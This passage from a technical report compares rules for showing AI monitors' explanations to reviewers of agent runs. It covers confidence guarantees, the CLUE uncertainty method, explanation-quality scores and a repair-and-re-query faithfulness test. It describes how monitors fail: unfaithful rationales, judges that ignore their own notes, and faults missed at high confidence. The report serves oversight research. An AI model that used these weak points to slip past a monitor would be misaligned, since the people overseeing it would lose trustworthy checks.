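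Such an explanation guarantees the verdict but not the confidence. Chagas and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest confidence that the classifier could have in any case that fits the explanation. With S for the classifier's score and E for the facts in the explanation, this is

$$\text{guarantee}(E) = \min_{x'\,\text{fits}\,E}\ \frac{1}{1+e^{-S(x')}}$$

for a positive verdict.

In an invented example, a simple monitor adds 1.5 to a run's score if the eligibility check is missing and subtracts 1.5 if it is present. It also adds 1 if the refund is over $500 and subtracts 1 if not. It flags any run with a positive score.

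| Run | Score | Confidence | Minimal explanation | Confidence it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check, $800 refund | 2.5 | 0.92 | The check is missing | 0.62 |
| No check, $50 refund | 0.5 | 0.62 | The check is missing | 0.62 |

"The check is missing" is enough to guarantee a flag in both runs, so both get the same explanation. For the first run, adding the refund's size raises the guaranteed confidence to 0.92. For the second, no explanation can guarantee more than 0.62, because every true explanation also covers the run itself, where the monitor's confidence was 0.62. The reviewer of the second run needs to know that the small refund lowered the monitor's confidence, but the minimal explanation omits this.

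To find an explanation that preserves confidence, Chagas and colleagues start with every fact about the case and try removing them one at a time. They leave a fact out only if the guarantee stays above a chosen level. One pass is enough, since removing more facts cannot raise the guarantee.

On one class of a spam dataset, the classifier's average confidence was 0.92, but ordinary explanations guaranteed a confidence of only 0.52 on average. Explanations that preserved confidence guaranteed 0.89 and used about 19 of the 57 features instead of 13. In 34% of these cases, though, a different explanation of the same length as the original gave a stronger guarantee.

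The guarantee concerns the classifier's confidence, not whether its verdict is true. The method also needs a complete logical description of the classifier, which is impractical for an LLM. The lesson for monitors is that a rationale for a verdict with 0.60 confidence shouldn't read like one for a verdict with 0.95 confidence.

A language model can also try to explain its own uncertainty. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, describe a method called CLUE, which works in three stages:

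1. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for "supports", "refutes" and "neutral".
2. It uses the model's attention weights, which record how strongly the model links words to one another, to find pairs of phrases that matter to the answer. Another LLM labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. It gives the model the three most important pairs and asks how they affect its certainty.

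Sun and colleagues tested whether the explanations were faithful by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into the text. Faithful explanations should mention an inserted word more often when it changed the model's uncertainty. The correlation between mentions and changes in uncertainty was slightly negative for all three main models with an ordinary prompt (−0.03 to −0.13) and slightly positive with the best version of CLUE (0.02 to 0.10).

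Twelve people also ranked the explanations, three at a time. Two of the three came from CLUE each time, so random ranking would put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time. The participants put one first 68% of the time for overall quality and 73% of the time for helpfulness, which is only a little better than chance.

Warren and colleagues used CLUE in their experiment and found that it did not clearly improve decisions. People used the AI's wrong verdicts 32% of the time with an explanation of its uncertainty, 39% with an explanation of its verdict and 36% with the certainty figure alone. These differences were not statistically significant. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory and confusing. One explanation of a 31% certainty could easily confuse readers because it describes agreement between the phrase "expended to" in the evidence and "invested in building"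 in the claim.

The case for explaining uncertainty therefore rests more on logic than on measured gains. Stating the open question, as in the refund text above, would probably be more useful than listing matching phrases. CLUE covers only conflicts and agreements in the evidence, but a monitor's confidence may also be low because its prompt is ambiguous or the log lacks a necessary record. The text for the lowest tier should be able to mention these reasons too.

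### Rule 4: score the explanation separately

1. Calculate a score s for the quality of the explanation.
2. If c ≥ λ and s ≥ τ, show the explanation.
3. Otherwise, show the verdict and c without it.

The score could come from a classifier trained on labelled explanations, from a second LLM that judges whether repairing the cited step would make the run clean, or from how often repeated runs of the monitor cite the same step. The extra compute ranges from almost none for a small classifier to several more calls per flag for repeated runs.

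The gain depends on how good the score is. A score that passes 80% of right citations and 30% of wrong ones at every confidence would have an AUROC of 0.75. A weaker score that passes 80% of right citations and 52% of wrong ones would have an AUROC of 0.64, which is what the explanation filter REX reached on human ratings.

| Rule | Shown | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 0.90, no second score | 100 | 86 | 14 |
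| Confidence of at least 0.90, better score | 73 | 69 | 4 |
| Confidence of at least 0.75, better score | 109 | 97 | 12 |
| Confidence of at least 0.75, weaker score | 117 | 97 | 20 |

With the better score, the operator can lower the confidence threshold to 0.75 and show more right explanations and fewer wrong ones than with the single threshold. The weaker score gives 11 more right explanations but also six more wrong ones. The confidence threshold is still useful with the better score, because dropping it would add about seven right explanations and nine wrong ones from the least confident group.

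Stradiotti and colleagues suggest two ways to set the threshold for the score. The operator can reject as many cases as people have time to handle, or reject the same share of explanations as were poor in the training data. On this queue, the second method would hide about 35% of explanations.

A strict test of explanations can leave very few to show. *ProofPatch* (2026) covers mathematical statements translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and looks for translations that don't match the original. On 143 graduate-level statements, an LLM judge flagged 78, 40 of them correctly. A method that relied on evidence checked by Lean flagged only eight, seven of them correctly. A monitor that showed only explanations backed by such evidence would seldom mislead reviewers, but it would leave most flags unexplained.

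A better score also doesn't guarantee a better gate. Xu tried to predict which verdicts were one-sided despite conflicting evidence. Confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.69, and adding another model's analysis of which parts of the claim the evidence supported or refuted raised it to 0.78. But a gate that combined the two signals let through about as many errors as a confidence threshold that accepted a similar share of cases (20.0% against 20.7%).

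### Rule 5: record the evidence first, then ask again

1. Before giving a verdict, the monitor lists each requirement of the procedure and quotes the log line that meets it. The software locks these notes.
2. The monitor gives its verdict and cites a step, using only the notes.
3. If the verdict is "faulty", the software makes a copy of the run and repairs the fault that the monitor cited. It then asks for a new verdict in a fresh prompt.
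4. It makes a second copy with a harmless change to another step and asks again.
5. If the repaired copy gets "clean" and the harmless change leaves the verdict at "faulty", the software shows the explanation. Otherwise, it shows only the quotations.

Each flag needs at least two extra calls, plus the work of writing the repair. At the $0.42 per trajectory that Apollo Research reported for Opus 4.8, two extra calls for each of 200 flags would cost about $168. The note-taking applies to every run, and Tapwal and colleagues call its overhead modest but did not measure it.

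**Listing evidence before the verdict.** The Proof-Before-Preference method made small judge models much harder to sway with labels and padding. Xu's results are less encouraging. In one test, judges listed the evidence for and against a claim, then received the list in a fresh prompt and gave a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 18% of claims with conflicting evidence, down from 29%, but wrongly called one-sided evidence "conflicting" in 20% of cases, up from 9%. An open 120-billion-parameter GPT model improved without that side effect, while Mistral Small 4 didn't improve.

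Locking the notes also doesn't force a judge to use them. In 18 of the 27 cases where GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side, its notes contained evidence for the other side. An operator could have software compare the notes with the verdict and send any mismatch to a reviewer.

**Removing the cited step.** *SelfCite* (2025), which trains models to cite sentences from a document, measures two things about a citation. *Necessity* is how far the probability of the model's statement falls when the cited sentences are removed, and *sufficiency* is how well it holds up when only those sentences remain. Writing x for the run and x₋ for the run without the cited step, an operator could measure the necessity of a step citation as

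$$P(\text{faulty} \mid x) - P(\text{faulty} \mid x_{-}).$$

Both measures are misleading in the refund case. If the software deletes the refund at step 4, the agent still tells the customer the money is on its way, so the run has a new fault and the monitor should still flag it. If the monitor sees only the refund call, the eligibility check will seem to be missing even when the agent did it. The right edit is to insert the check, with a positive result, before the refund.

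Deletion works poorly in other settings too. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether models drew a claim from the source they cite. Across six models, the effect of deleting a passage distinguished claims drawn from the cited source from those that weren't with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. The paper suggests that deletion removes support from every possible answer at once, so the model doesn't have to choose between them. Replacing a step with its correct version does make the model choose, because the edited run should be clean.

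**Replacing the cited step.** *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tests legal reasoning by keeping the facts of a case fixed, changing the legal authority that the model must apply and checking whether the verdict changes. An unchanged verdict can be correct, since two authorities can lead to the same outcome, so the study relies mainly on cases where the correct answers differ. A monitor's operator has the same problem when a run has two faults. Repairing only the cited fault won't clear the run, so a correct citation will fail the test.

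Mohammadi's pairs of faulty and clean runs show how well replacement can work. Four fault types leave the agent's reply unchanged, and on these the 14-billion-parameter judge always cited the right step. It also flagged the faulty run and passed its clean original in all 151 available pairs of these types, so repairing the cited fault would have changed the verdict each time.

The 8-billion-parameter judge flagged every clean run, so repairing a fault would not have changed its verdict. Rule 5 tests faithfulness, meaning whether the verdict depended on the fault that the rationale names. It would therefore hide all of this judge's rationales, even those that cited the right step. The software would still show the quotations, which could help a reviewer who only wants to find the fault.

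A false explanation can also pass. If a monitor raises a false alarm because it misreads a customer's email address, and it cites the step containing the address, replacing that step may remove the address. The verdict then changes to "clean", and the software shows the explanation, which correctly identifies the step that caused the alarm even though the alarm was wrong.

Models also respond imperfectly to edits. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reports that a language agent responded correctly to 69% of edits that changed what the evidence supported and to 92% of paraphrases. If a monitor's verdict changed after 69% of repairs to real faults and 8% of other edits, the repair test would pass 90 correct citations and 6 wrong ones from the queue. If every false alarm also passed because the monitor had misread the cited step, 36 wrong citations would pass.

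On a live system, the software must also supply a result for any step it inserts. A read-only eligibility lookup may be safe to run, but the software can't issue a second refund just to get a result. Mohammadi's simulated shop avoids this problem by replaying each edited run from the start.

### The rules compared

The first two rows and the tiers use the step accuracies in the queue. The last two rows also depend on the assumed rates given above, so their figures are less certain.

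| Rule | Right steps shown | Wrong steps shown | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 131 | 69 | Confidence with explanations, for people checking facts |
| One threshold at 0.90 | 86 | 14 | Proposal, with no direct test on monitors |
| Tiers | 121, including 35 as quotations | 39, including 25 as quotations | Quotations for uncertain cases, and a two-tier version without a clear benefit |
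| Two scores, confidence of at least 0.75 | 97 | 12 | Explanation scores for tabular classifiers |
| Evidence first, then ask again | 90 | 6 to 36 | Locked evidence for summaries, and edits as a way to audit models |

The two-tier version is the adaptive rule of Bansal and colleagues, which explained the AI's top two answers when the AI was unsure. Stradiotti and colleagues tested a score for withholding both the prediction and the explanation. The three-tier rule, the use of two scores on a monitor's flags, and the complete re-query procedure are proposals inferred from this evidence.

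An operator can also combine these rules. For example, the software could re-query only the 60 flags at 0.80, where right and wrong citations are most evenly mixed, and use the tiers for the rest.

### Explanations of clean verdicts

Most verdicts on live traffic are "clean", and reviewers can't read an explanation for each one. Suppose 5% of 1,000 runs are faulty and a monitor with no false alarms detects 86% of the faults, as Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter judge did. The monitor would give 957 clean verdicts, of which seven would be wrong. The operator should store the explanations of clean verdicts and show them only when someone reviews the run.

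A verdict that a run is clean has no faulty step to cite, so its explanation tends to be a general assurance, like the one Mohammadi's judge wrote for the run with the invented subscription cancellation. The checklist in rule 5 is easier to verify, provided that it also covers each claim in the agent's reply. The entry for the invented cancellation would then be empty because no line supports it, and software could send any run with an empty entry to a reviewer, whatever the verdict.

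The operator should also send low-confidence clean verdicts to a reviewer, with a statement of what is unclear. Because the monitor can miss a fault and still report high confidence, the operator should include a random sample of high-confidence clean verdicts in the review.

For a clean verdict, the software instead adds a fault to the run, re-queries the monitor, and checks whether the verdict changes to "faulty". If a monitor reports that the agent confirmed eligibility but still passes the run after the software deletes the eligibility check, its verdict didn't depend on that check. An operator can do this in advance on a set of test runs, so live monitoring needs no extra queries. For Mohammadi's judge, the test would have shown that three of the four invented promises almost never changed its verdict. The operator could then add a separate check of the agent's replies before relying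 on the monitor's clean verdicts.
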